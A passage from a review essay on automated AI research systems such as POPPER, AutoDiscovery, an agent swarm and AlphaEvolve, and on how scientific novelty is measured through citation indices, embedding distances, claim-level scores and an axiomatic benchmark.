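| 2 | Whether ZAP70 activity correlates with interleukin-2 genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Whether inherited variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the pathway | none (the test failed) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
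| 4 | Whether rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues do not report values for the failed third round, but their final total implies that it counted as 0.5. The product passes 10 in round 4, and POPPER validates the hypothesis.

The test of POPPER's error rate used datasets with shuffled columns, so that the null hypothesis was true. POPPER wrongly validated 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of hypotheses on three benchmarks, against a target of 10%, and it detected 58% to 64% of the real effects. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, produced 17% to 31% false positives on the same tasks. Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also did one of the tasks by hand. Their accuracy was similar to POPPER's, although nine people are too few to detect a modest difference, and POPPER was nearly ten times faster.

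Of the assumptions behind the mathematical guarantee, the hardest to satisfy is that every tested statement follows from the null. Round 2 shows the difficulty. Immune cells called T cells use ZAP70 and also make interleukin-2, so tissues with many T cells will show more of both even if ZAP70 does not regulate anything. This correlation is real, but it does not refute the null. Shuffling a column can remove this kind of correlation along with the real effects, so the measured error rates may be lower than the error rates on messy real data.

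A language model checks that assumption. It judged 85% of a sample of proposed tests to be strongly implied by the hypothesis, while three of the researchers judged 77% to be. When Huang and colleagues removed this check, false positives rose to 34% and 30% on the two genetics benchmarks. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they reached 78% on one of them. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably do better, but the 10% error rate still holds only if the model reasons correctly about the subject.

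The name POPPER is also a little misleading. Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their hypotheses, whereas POPPER is designed to reject the null. Rejecting the null is evidence for the scientist's hypothesis, and if the budget runs out first, that hypothesis is merely unproven.

### AutoDiscovery: looking for surprises

POPPER needs someone to propose a hypothesis, whereas *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder et al., 2025) starts with only a dataset and chooses what to investigate. It favours experiments whose results change the model's estimate of whether a hypothesis is true.

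To measure what a language model believes about a hypothesis, the system asks it n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the yes answers, k_prior. It then runs an analysis, shows the model the result, and asks n times again, which gives k_post. The counts define two Beta distributions, which are curves over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1:

- before the result: Beta(1 + k_prior, 1 + n − k_prior)
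- after the result: Beta(1 + k_prior + k_post, 1 + (n − k_prior) + (n − k_post))

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). **Bayesian surprise** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first distribution to the second, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The system sets the score to zero unless the mean crosses 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues used n = 30 for GPT-4o. Suppose the model answers yes 24 times before the experiment and 3 times after it. The first distribution is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78, and the second is Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45. Because the mean has crossed 0.5, this counts as a surprise, with a divergence of about 7.6.

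Now suppose that the model answers yes 9 times after the experiment, down from 24. The second curve pools the answers from before and after, so the earlier answers keep half the weight. The curve is therefore Beta(34, 28), whose mean is 0.55, and the score is zero despite the big change. Starting from 24 yes answers, the count has to fall to 6 or fewer for the score to be above zero.

The system then searches a tree in which each new hypothesis builds on the ones above it. It chooses branches by a score, which is the share of a branch's past experiments that were surprising plus a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. A branch with no surprises in 2 visits can therefore be chosen over one with 4 surprises in 10. The score counts each experiment only as surprising or not, regardless of how large the surprise was.

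With 500 hypotheses per dataset on 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler strategies. Agarwal and colleagues also report that 67% of the surprises also surprised people, compared with 11% to 21% when the system instead optimized for the model's direct ratings of surprise, interest or usefulness. These people held master's or doctoral degrees in technical subjects, were recruited through the survey platform Prolific, and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The paper calls them domain experts, but some reported little familiarity with the data.

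The same people rated how interesting and useful the hypotheses were, and these ratings differed little between the signals used to guide the search. Average interest was between 0.73 and 0.76 for every signal. So Bayesian surprise finds results that people did not expect, but there is no sign that people find those results more interesting.

The main objection is that surprise is measured against whatever the model happens to have learned, which is in effect the reference corpus and which nobody can inspect. A well-known effect will count as surprising if it was missing from the model's training data, while a dataset's most important finding will not if the model was trained on the paper behind the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues accept this. They describe their aim as expanding the model's own knowledge, expect the limits of that knowledge to approach the limits of human knowledge as models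 improve, and suggest adding information from the literature.

A second and possibly more serious problem is false positives. A system that runs 500 analyses on one dataset and rewards unexpected results will also reward flukes, since accidental patterns are usually unexpected. If all 500 tested effects were absent, a conventional 5% significance threshold would still produce about 25 apparent discoveries. AutoDiscovery has nothing like POPPER's running product to limit these errors. The two methods would work well together, with POPPER testing AutoDiscovery's surprising results on data the search has not used.

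### A swarm with no ideas supplied

Gusev and Bernal Neira imposed far less procedure on the model than the co-scientist, POPPER and AutoDiscovery do. They gave their agents little more than a scope (one topic or a whole field), some papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress. Thousands of agents ran in two commercial coding tools, mostly on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and could start more agents as they saw fit. People did not supply research ideas or correct results, but they decided when to ask for papers and which of the agents' suggested topics to write up.

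The five theoretical scopes were mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimization where some quantities must be whole numbers), quantum algorithms for optimization, molecular thermodynamics, transport theory and aggregation kinetics. In a sixth, catalysis, the agents were to propose laboratory experiments. The 45 potential papers include 22 complete drafts, 14 of them in mixed-integer programming. There was one draft each in thermodynamics, transport and aggregation. Several drafts claim to settle published conjectures. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, while the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

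The agents had to check every result in the strongest way that the subject allowed. An agent with no memory of the work reviewed each result, and agents running on one company's models checked work from the other's. The agents also independently recalculated numerical results and used Lean, a proof assistant, to check proofs of some theorems. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major error in the part they have read, but they have not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the drafts' claims. The full review would take them months.

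In the mixed-integer work, one of these checks failed at first, and the agents found and fixed the error without human help. They had built a program that computes a lower bound for an optimization problem, together with a certificate that a separate verifier, also written by the agents, can check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit by agents found that the verifier had accepted invalid steps. After they repaired it and rechecked the old records, 188 bounds were still valid, and a new run certified 203.

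Gusev and Bernal Neira tried existing research systems, which did not transfer to their fields, and then built several generations of their own. They concluded that the structure they kept adding mostly hindered the work, because the agents kept stopping to wait for a person. After they removed it, they had results in a day. Their explanation is plausible, but they ran no controlled comparison. They changed the amount of structure, the models and their own involvement over the same few months, and none of their earlier systems got far enough to be judged.

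### Agents that choose their own question

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that less structure is always better. In the first of 13 development runs, the agent was given no field and no procedure for choosing a question. It listed two candidates, chose a calculation about a classic probability puzzle, and finished after 12 minutes of the three hours available. The swarm differed in several ways that could explain the contrast, including its collection of papers and its instruction to keep going.

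To form a research question, the agent in Fujimura's final system lists recent technologies, looks for problems outside computer science that each might help to solve, and writes at least 12 candidate questions. It discards any whose answer follows from definitions or that can't be checked against public data. A different model criticizes the best five, and the agent then chooses one using its own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. People set the general area, which was societal problems that open data can address, but took no part in choosing the question.

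Fujimura reports five consecutive runs without discarding any. Each run produced a complete paper whose numbers another model could reproduce. The topics were tree cover, temperature forecasts, crop diversity and, in two runs, wetlands. Two of the papers reported mainly negative results. In a third, a method for estimating yearly change in crops beat the alternative but did worse than predicting no change.

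Two AI reviewers from other companies, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then scored the papers from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Clarity | 2.3 | 2.0 |

In 19 of 20 reviews, the reviewer judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No people scored the papers, and nobody has calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so the absolute scores mean little. The order of the scores is more informative, since both reviewers rated correctness well above novelty and generality. The agent had selected its questions for novelty and generality, so its own ratings were a poor guide to how other models would rate the results.

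The field named in the instructions also strongly affected what the agents proposed. When it was computer science, they kept proposing studies of caches and coding tools. After Fujimura replaced it with a short hint about societal problems, 14 of the 15 candidates in the next run were about society.

### Can a language model make the jump?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) attributes low novelty to language models lacking the mechanism for abduction, though they are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. If this is right, no change of procedure would fix the problem.

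The argument rests on the history of general relativity. When Einstein began work on the theory in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity matched observation almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so induction could not have produced the theory. Deduction could not have either, because it only derives the consequences of assumptions. Zahavy grants that a modern model could plausibly derive the equations if given Einstein's assumptions.

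Einstein found the crucial assumption, that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable, by imagining a person in a sealed box accelerating through space, where released objects would seem to fall as they do on Earth. Zahavy calls this a simulation of bodily experience and argues that language models cannot do it because they handle words without access to what the words refer to. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests a world model, a learned simulation of physical surroundings in which an agent can act. On this view, The AI Scientist only recombines existing concepts, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, needs a score to guide its improvements.

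Whether language models can perform abduction depends largely on how it is defined. Zahavy defines it as inferring either a case or a new rule to explain a surprising result. Language models can clearly infer cases, such as that the yeast is dead. Zahavy also says that an abductive leap is needed to solve ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples, but that such puzzles lack the imagined physical experience behind Einstein's insight. The remaining dispute is whether language models can invent a new basic principle, and whether doing so requires something like a body.

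Three of the replies deny that a body is necessary:

- **Another route to the same theory.** Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report a public reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations from quantum field theory, largely by deduction. Feynman knew where the argument had to end, however, which makes a derivation much easier to find.
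- **Recognizing that two things are one.** Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, argues that a good diagram can expose a hidden structure without any physical experience. The example is a model that looked at a figure from gravitational-wave research, proposed that its central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass, and then verified the match. If the episode is as described, it refutes the claim that abduction always needs a body. Farmer treats it as a single demonstration of possibility and proposes a benchmark to find out how often models can do this.
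- **A purely mathematical crisis.** Balani and Panda use Max Planck's proposal of 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. In their account, classical theory predicted infinite energy, and Planck changed the assumptions with no bodily simulation. The history is shakier than they suggest, because Planck was working from new infrared measurements that contradicted the accepted formula. But the example still works against the need for a body.

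Balani and Panda nevertheless agree with Zahavy that language models cannot make the jump. They argue that a model with fixed weights faces no physical consequences for a wrong belief, so nothing forces it to give up a rule. They cite tests in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as questions became harder, while the spread of their answers, a sign of uncertainty, barely changed. The argument is reasonable for a model on its own but less convincing for a research agent, because the surrounding software can impose consequences for errors. POPPER, for example, leaves a hypothesis unvalidated when its tests fail, whether or not the model's output still supports the hypothesis.

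No experiment has settled the matter. Asking a current model to invent general relativity would prove nothing, because its training data already describes the theory. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) proposes a more modest measurement for problems where a program can compute the default answer and certify that it is wrong. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) identifies four ways new content arises in mathematics and leaves open whether any is abduction in Peirce's sense. This suggests that a single answer may not fit every field.

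Whether Zahavy's claim is true matters less for most research than the paper's title implies. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that most scientific progress consists of small steps within accepted principles, and that published work by people also recombines what is known. Others can check whether a particular recombination is correct and new. If true, Zahavy's claim would limit how revolutionary these systems can be, but it would not explain why Fujimura's agents received low novelty ratings for questions about wetlands, which required no new principles.

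### The price of generality

It is more useful to ask what a person has to supply when one of these systems moves to a new field, and what then separates good output from bad, than to look at how the system works, which makes it hard to sort pipelines from frameworks.

AlphaEvolve is the clearest example of a framework that is hard to classify as general or field-specific. The user supplies a program that scores any candidate solution. The system keeps a collection of scored programs, shows some of them to a language model, asks it for changes, then runs the changed versions and adds them to the collection. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, and also improved how Google schedules work in its data centres. Only the scorer and the starting program had to change between the two problems. The search method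 is therefore general, but it needs a scorer specific to each problem. AlphaEvolve cannot work on questions for which nobody can write one, such as why a historical economy collapsed.

The newer AI Scientist needs no template, which makes it more general than its predecessor, but only within machine learning, because every experiment still has to be a program that finishes within hours. The swarm had no scorer and could work on any topic with a literature.

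| System | What a person supplies for a new field | What separates good output from bad |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A scoring program | The scoring program |
| The AI Scientist, without templates | A topic, within machine learning | Results of experiments in code, then a model's review |
| POPPER | A hypothesis and datasets | Statistical tests, whose relevance a model judges |
| AutoDiscovery | A dataset | A change in the model's own answers |
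| AI co-scientist | A research goal | A model's comparisons, until someone runs a laboratory test |
| The swarm | A scope, papers and tools | Proofs and recalculation where possible, otherwise review by agents |

Generality makes verification harder. A verifier applies a field's own standard for a correct answer, but a system that accepts any question will receive many for which no such standard exists in a form a computer can apply. An automated system must then rely on an evaluator that can give an opinion on any subject, usually a language model. The swarm could check its theorems in Lean, but its catalysis work ended in eight proposals that nobody has tested.

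The trade-off is a tendency that more general verifiers can weaken. Lean can already check proofs in any mathematics that someone can state formally. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that researchers have begun to formalize parts of physics and chemistry, including theories of how gases stick to surfaces. However, a formal proof in chemistry doesn't show that its assumptions describe the real material.

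A builder can also require a way to check answers and accept a narrower range of questions. Fujimura's agents had to choose questions whose answers could be checked against public data. The five runs had no access to one another, yet the agents in all five considered the same satellite dataset, and four of the five papers used data of that kind.

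## What novelty means and how it is computed

Whether work is new depends on what it is compared with. Each of Fujimura's four papers based on satellite data could be new relative to the published literature and still look repetitive next to the other three.

### Novelty depends on a reference corpus

*An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) writes a novelty score as s(P, C), where P is the paper or idea, C is the reference corpus it is compared with, and s is the rule or model that produces the score.

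Novelty in this sense is separate from correctness, importance, surprise and quality, which people also want from research. A false theorem can be new, because correctness does not depend on what earlier papers contain. Counting the bricks in a particular wall would give a new but unimportant result. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that experts disagree about importance. Surprise depends on what somebody believed beforehand, so the first measurement of a quantity that theory had predicted correctly is new but not surprising. Quality concerns how well people carried out and explained the work, and an excellent study can repeat an earlier one.

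The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished psychological novelty, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical novelty, where nobody has had it before. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, turn both into numbers for agents that repeatedly modify a program and keep the changes that help. Their psychological score is

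(1/N) × Σ nᵢ,

where N is the number of attempts and nᵢ is 1 if attempt i differs from all the agent's earlier attempts and 0 otherwise. The result depends heavily on what counts as different. If an agent sets the learning rate to 0.001 and later to 0.002, the second attempt is new when the comparison includes the value but not when it covers only which setting changed. Six models scored 0.84 to 0.96 on the first version and 0.22 to 0.48 on the second.

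The historical score is less convincing because it counts an idea as new unless the model's written reasoning attributes it to a specific outside source. A model that reuses a well-known trick without citing its source therefore gets full credit. Measuring historical novelty in Boden's sense would require a record of everything anyone has ever thought, so every practical measure uses a database instead.

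A paper can also be new in its problem, method or result without being new in the others. Suppose an agent proves a theorem without knowing that an obscure journal printed it in 1962. If the corpus lacks that journal, the novelty score will be high because the theorem is new relative to the corpus, even though it was published before.

Moving a known method to another field is harder to classify. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers can use the same arithmetic to estimate how many bugs remain in a program from the overlap between two inspectors' lists. Whether the method counts as new depends on whether the corpus includes ecology. It is more accurate to call the method "new to software engineering", and the result for any particular program is new either way.

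A replication deliberately repeats an earlier problem and method. If it confirms the earlier finding, it adds evidence but little novelty, so valuable work can score low. If it contradicts the finding, its result is new. A negative result is new if nobody has reported that the approach fails. But researchers often leave failures unpublished, so an idea can be absent from the corpus even though several laboratories have tried and abandoned it.

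### Metrics from citations

Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measure novelty by looking for unusual combinations in a paper's reference list. They take every pair of journals that the paper cites and compare how often other papers cite the two together with how often chance would produce that pair:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the expected count.

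The expected count comes from shuffling the citation links between papers many times while keeping the number of citations each paper gives and receives. A negative z means the journal pair is rarer than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*. A paper's median z describes how conventional its references are overall, and the 10th percentile describes its most unusual combinations.

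Across 17.9 million papers, those with mostly conventional references and a few very unusual pairs were the most likely to become hits, meaning that they were in the top 5% by citations after eight years. The hit rate was 9.1% for these papers, 5.8% for papers that were only conventional, 5.3% for those that were only unusual, and 2.1% for those that were neither. These rates measure impact, so they do not establish that the score of Uzzi et al. measures novelty. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) tested that directly by comparing scores with tags that experts had attached to papers. It supported the Uzzi score and questioned a rival that looks for journal pairs nobody has cited together before.

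Journals are a crude stand-in for ideas. *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* publish work from every field, and *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports that these three accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations in one analysis. Other versions of the measure therefore replace journals with something closer to a paper's content. Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto's *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding* (2021) compares the meanings of the cited papers' titles, and *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) uses distances between a paper's standard subject terms. All of these measures detect new combinations of existing elements and can miss an element that is itself new. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also uses a measure that counts a paper as novel if it introduces a noun phrase that at least one later paper reuses.

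The disruption index looks at what happens after publication. Let N_F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

The disruption index, D, is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it alone. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references (N_R), D is (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. If the paper had also cited a few famous works, N_R might be 460 and D would fall to 0.04, although the paper's own contribution had not changed. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score by definition. Missing reference data can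 therefore make a paper look highly disruptive when it is not.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, find that the average D falls as reference lists grow to about 30 entries and then stays near zero. They propose computing the index against one reference at a time and averaging the results. With this version, they find that disruption increases with team size. This reverses the influential finding of *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), which used the original index.

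*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) defends the original finding, which Wu co-authored. One of its examples is the 1995 paper that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, in sodium, soon after another group had produced one in rubidium. The sodium work extended the earlier discovery and won a share of a Nobel Prize. The original index gives the paper −0.55, while the one-reference version gives it +0.61.

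This happens because averaging gives obscure references the same weight as famous ones. If 1,000 papers cite the focal paper and only 100 cite one of its references, at most 100 can cite both, so the score against that reference cannot be lower than 0.8. With enough such references, almost any major paper will look disruptive. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had a negative original score, and 106 of those had a positive one-reference score.

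The one-reference version distinguishes Nobel papers from ordinary ones better than the original index does, but taking the absolute value of the original index also improves its performance. A measure can do well on this test by finding important papers, whether or not they displaced earlier work. The two sides also disagree about whether the original index changes as reference lists grow, and Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) concludes that the index and its variants need more validation before anyone uses them to evaluate research.

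Research agents need scores for ideas, but citation measures are poorly suited to this. The disruption index requires years of later citations, and the journal-pair score requires a reference list, which an idea may not have.

### Metrics from text

An idea's score has to be computed from its text. An **embedding** is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A list of two numbers would place each text on a flat map, and real embeddings work the same way with hundreds of numbers. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding*, learned 300 numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in 23 million scientific abstracts, then averaged the numbers for all the words in a paper's title and abstract.

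The usual distance between two embeddings a and b is the cosine distance,

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The simplest novelty score is the distance from P to the nearest earlier paper:

s(P, C) = the smallest d(P, c) over all c in C.

Yin and colleagues use this score and several variants, such as the 1st or 5th percentile of a paper's distances to earlier papers. They also asked about 800 scientists to describe the novelty of one of their own papers. Scores tended to be higher when the scientists said they had discovered something, such as a phenomenon or molecule. The scores had little relation to claims of new explanations and a weak negative relation to claims of new methods and materials. One plausible reason is that a discovery often introduces a new word, while a new method may use the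 vocabulary of the methods it improves on.

Raw distances are also hard to compare between fields, because papers in a crowded field lie close together. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, designed **relative neighbour density** to work across fields. It calculates the average distance from the idea to its 50 nearest papers, then does the same for each of the idea's 100 nearest papers. The score is the percentage of those 100 papers whose average distance is no larger than the idea's, so an idea scores 100 if it is at least as isolated as all of them.

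Both scores treat a paper as a single point. *NovAScore* instead splits a document into separate claims and checks each one against a bank of earlier claims. Ai, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *NovAScore*, define the score for a document with n claims as

(1/n) × Σ Nᵢ × wᵢ,

where Nᵢ is 1 if claim i is new and 0 if it is not. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a claim that belongs in a summary of the document. Less important claims usually get a lower weight, which depends on the share of important claims. Suppose that a document has five claims, two of them important, and that one important claim and one minor claim are new. With the settings that Ai and colleagues used for one of their datasets, the minor weight is about 0.70, and the score is (1 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.34. They developed and tested the method on news articles.

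### Five papers and two ideas

A small example shows how these text scores can disagree. For simplicity, each paper is a point on a line, and the distance between papers is ordinary distance. The corpus has three papers on image classifiers, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and two on the chemistry of medieval glass, at 10 and 16. Idea X, about image classifiers, is at 4, and idea Y, about glass, is at 13.

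The nearest paper to X is 2 units away and the nearest to Y is 3, so Y looks more novel by that distance. Relative neighbour density, computed here with two neighbours instead of 50 and 100, gives the opposite ranking. X is on average 2.5 units from its two nearest papers. Those two papers are on average 1.5 and 1 units from their own two nearest papers, so X is more isolated than both and scores 100. The average for Y is 3, but its two neighbours have averages of 7 and 10, so Y is less isolated than both and scores 0.

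Now suppose that X and Y each make three claims. Each of the three classifier papers already contains one of X's claims, and one of the glass papers contains one of Y's.

| Score | Idea X (image classifiers) | Idea Y (medieval glass) | More novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest paper | 2 | 3 | Y |
| Relative neighbour density | 100 | 0 | X |
| Share of claims that are new | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Y |

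No calculation can settle which ranking is right. Y is far from other work partly because few people study medieval glass, and relative neighbour density corrects for this. But the correction ranks X first, even though none of X's individual claims is new. Some people would still call X novel if nobody has combined its three claims before, and Uzzi et al. based their measure on that view.

### Why reviewers' scores are a poor test

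One obvious way to choose between novelty metrics is to compare them with expert ratings. In 2022 and 2023 the machine-learning conference ICLR asked reviewers to rate each paper's technical and empirical novelty. Liu and Zhai used these ratings to test eight novelty systems. For each kind of novelty, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers largely agreed, which should have made the two groups easy to tell apart.

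Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Seven of the eight systems had Spearman correlations of 0.18 or less with the reviewers' scores, and some were slightly negative. The exception was RAG-Novelty, a language model prompted with a paper's title and abstract, along with the average similarity and average date of the related papers retrieved. Its correlation was 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty.

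Two further tests suggest that RAG-Novelty was mostly detecting quality. When Liu and Zhai considered only accepted papers, its correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they gave it a random other paper's literature summary, its correlation barely changed (0.68 and 0.58). A score for s(P, C) should change when C does, so the rating must have come almost entirely from the title and abstract.

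The swap is stronger evidence than the correlation. In the technical sample, 88 of the 89 accepted papers came from the high-novelty group, so reviewers' ratings hardly varied among them. That narrow range would weaken almost any correlation with the ratings, whatever RAG-Novelty was measuring.

The same figures show a problem with reviewers' novelty ratings, which nearly coincided with acceptance. Of the 100 papers rated low in technical novelty, 99 were rejected. Perhaps novel papers are better, or perhaps reviewers also call a paper novel when they like it, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, a metric can match these ratings well by predicting acceptance, without comparing a paper with any earlier work.

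### The axiomatic benchmark

Liu and Zhai therefore built a test that needs no human ratings. They keep the paper fixed, change the reference corpus in a controlled way, and check whether the score moves in the right direction. Each change is called a probe, and the probes follow three axioms:

- **Redundancy:** the score should fall as the corpus covers more of the paper's content.
- **Relevance:** the score should rise as the corpus becomes less relevant to the paper.
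- **Time:** the score should fall as the corpus moves later, because later work absorbs more of the paper's ideas.

For an exact copy, for example, the requirement is s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C).

| Axiom | Change to the corpus | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Add an exact copy of the paper | Fall |
| Redundancy | Add a paraphrase of the paper | Fall |
| Redundancy | Plant 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its claims, reworded, in different papers | Fall further at each step |
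| Redundancy | Plant all its claims in their original wording | Fall |
| Redundancy | Plant all its claims in a single paper | Fall further than when they are spread out |
| Relevance | Use papers from a different domain | Rise |
| Relevance | Use papers on another task in the same domain | Rise, but by less |
| Relevance | Remove the papers it cites | Rise |
| Relevance | Keep only the papers it cites | Fall below the score without them |
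| Time | Use each quarter of the corpus in turn, from oldest to newest | Fall at each step |
| Time | Use papers published after it | Fall below the score for the newest quarter |

The tests used 100 papers from each of ten research topics in language processing, computer vision and biomedical AI. Each topic's collection held roughly 1,200 to 1,900 papers. A system passes a probe on a paper if its score moves in the right direction, and fails if the score moves the wrong way or doesn't change. Guessing would pass a simple probe about half the time.

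Eight of the ten systems produce a score that Liu and Zhai could test on most or all of the probes. SemNovel projects embeddings onto a flat map and measures distances there. FastTextLOF looks for titles that are outliers among other titles. The AI Scientist's novelty check searches for related papers and asks a language model for a verdict. AutoResearchClaw's check compares keywords and titles. The table gives the percentage of papers that passed each of five probes.

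| System | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims, spread out | Different domain | Papers published later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest paper | 100 | 99 | 66 | 100 | 42 |
| Relative neighbour density | 99 | 97 | 53 | 99 | 36 |
| SemNovel | 43 | 40 | 51 | 5 | 54 |
| FastTextLOF | 52 | 50 | not tested | 65 | 50 |
| NovAScore | 73 | 49 | 43 | 46 | 31 |
| The AI Scientist's check (three topics) | 70 | 73 | 50 | 89 | 40 |
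| RAG-Novelty | 28 | 26 | 24 | 29 | 17 |
| AutoResearchClaw's check | 100 | 60 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Distance measures catch copies and paraphrases almost perfectly, but they do much worse when a new paper's claims are spread over several earlier ones, as with idea X. No single paper in the corpus is then very similar to the new one. In 69% of cases, the nearest-paper distance fell further when one paper contained all the claims than when the claims were spread out. NovAScore's average fell by the same amount under both arrangements, as it should for a claim-level method, but NovAScore missed more than a quarter of exact copies.

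The other two systems do not score each paper, so Liu and Zhai adapted the redundancy test to them. One is a tournament in which a language model picks the better of two proposals. Adding a copy of the paper lowered its rank, but adding an unrelated paper lowered it about as much. The other, OpenNovelty, compares each contribution with retrieved papers and writes a report with evidence. It identified every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and 76% to 78% of cases in which the claims were spread out. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. It uses about half a million tokens (word fragments) per paper, so Liu and Zhai tested it on only 100 papers.

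Some failures come from the test setup. SemNovel redraws its map whenever the corpus changes, which distorts the comparison, but with one fixed map it passed the different-domain probe at least 99% of the time. In the time probes, however, no system reliably gave papers a lower score against a corpus of later work, even when that work cited them. The nearest-paper distance, the strongest system overall, tended to give higher scores against both older and newer literature, so it probably responds more to changes in vocabulary over time than to whether others have adopted the idea.

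Planted claims are artificial, so Liu and Zhai also collected 197 real cases where an ICLR reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. They added the named paper to the corpus and checked whether the score fell. The nearest-paper distance fell in only 25% of cases and relative neighbour density in 34%. NovAScore fell in 47 cases, rose in 47 and stayed the same in the rest. The named paper was often close enough to be useful, typically about the eighth nearest, but a measure that considers only the nearest paper cannot use it.

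A metric that passes every probe is not necessarily good, because the axioms are minimum requirements, all the papers are about AI, and a language model's own knowledge of the literature stays the same when the corpus changes. Some people will object to the redundancy axiom because combining known claims can be a contribution in itself. Liu and Zhai reply that a paper should still score lower when the corpus contains its claims than when it does not. This is a modest requirement, and it does not specify how much lower the score should be.

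### Judging the parts separately

Liu and Zhai, with two colleagues, went on to build ClaimNov, a check that judges claims separately before deciding on the whole. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, have a language model extract up to four claims from a proposal and label each as a problem, method, resource or result. For each claim the system retrieves earlier claims of the same type, and a model rates how fully each one covers it, from 1 to 5. The system converts these ratings to values e₁, e₂ and so on between 0 and 1, in descending order, and combines them:

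coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …).

The claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. The proposal's score is the weighted average of its claims' novelty, with claims about problems weighted most heavily.

The formula can overstate novelty. If one earlier paper fully covers a claim and nine others are irrelevant, the coverage is only about 0.5, so the claim looks half new. This matters less because a stronger language model makes the final decision after reading the matched claims and their sources.

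In the main test, Liu and colleagues rewrote each of 95 recent papers in four versions, each more heavily disguised than the last. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 versions and correctly identified the source of 366 of them. It rejected 1.5% of 400 machine-generated ideas that matched contributions researchers later published. Liu and colleagues then added one known contribution to each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov kept 91 of these, while the best existing check kept 76. A check should keep such ideas because most good papers build on something known.

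The test is easier than real use in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the disguises and gave the final verdicts. The corpus for each disguised paper also held at most 20 papers, including the source, whereas a research agent has to find the source among millions.

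## How far human experts agree about novelty

Developers of novelty checks usually evaluate them against human experts, but the experts also disagree with each other. Papers on the topic tend to include only a brief remark that novelty is subjective. "Subjective" can describe several different problems, some of which are easier to fix than others.

### What "subjective" can mean

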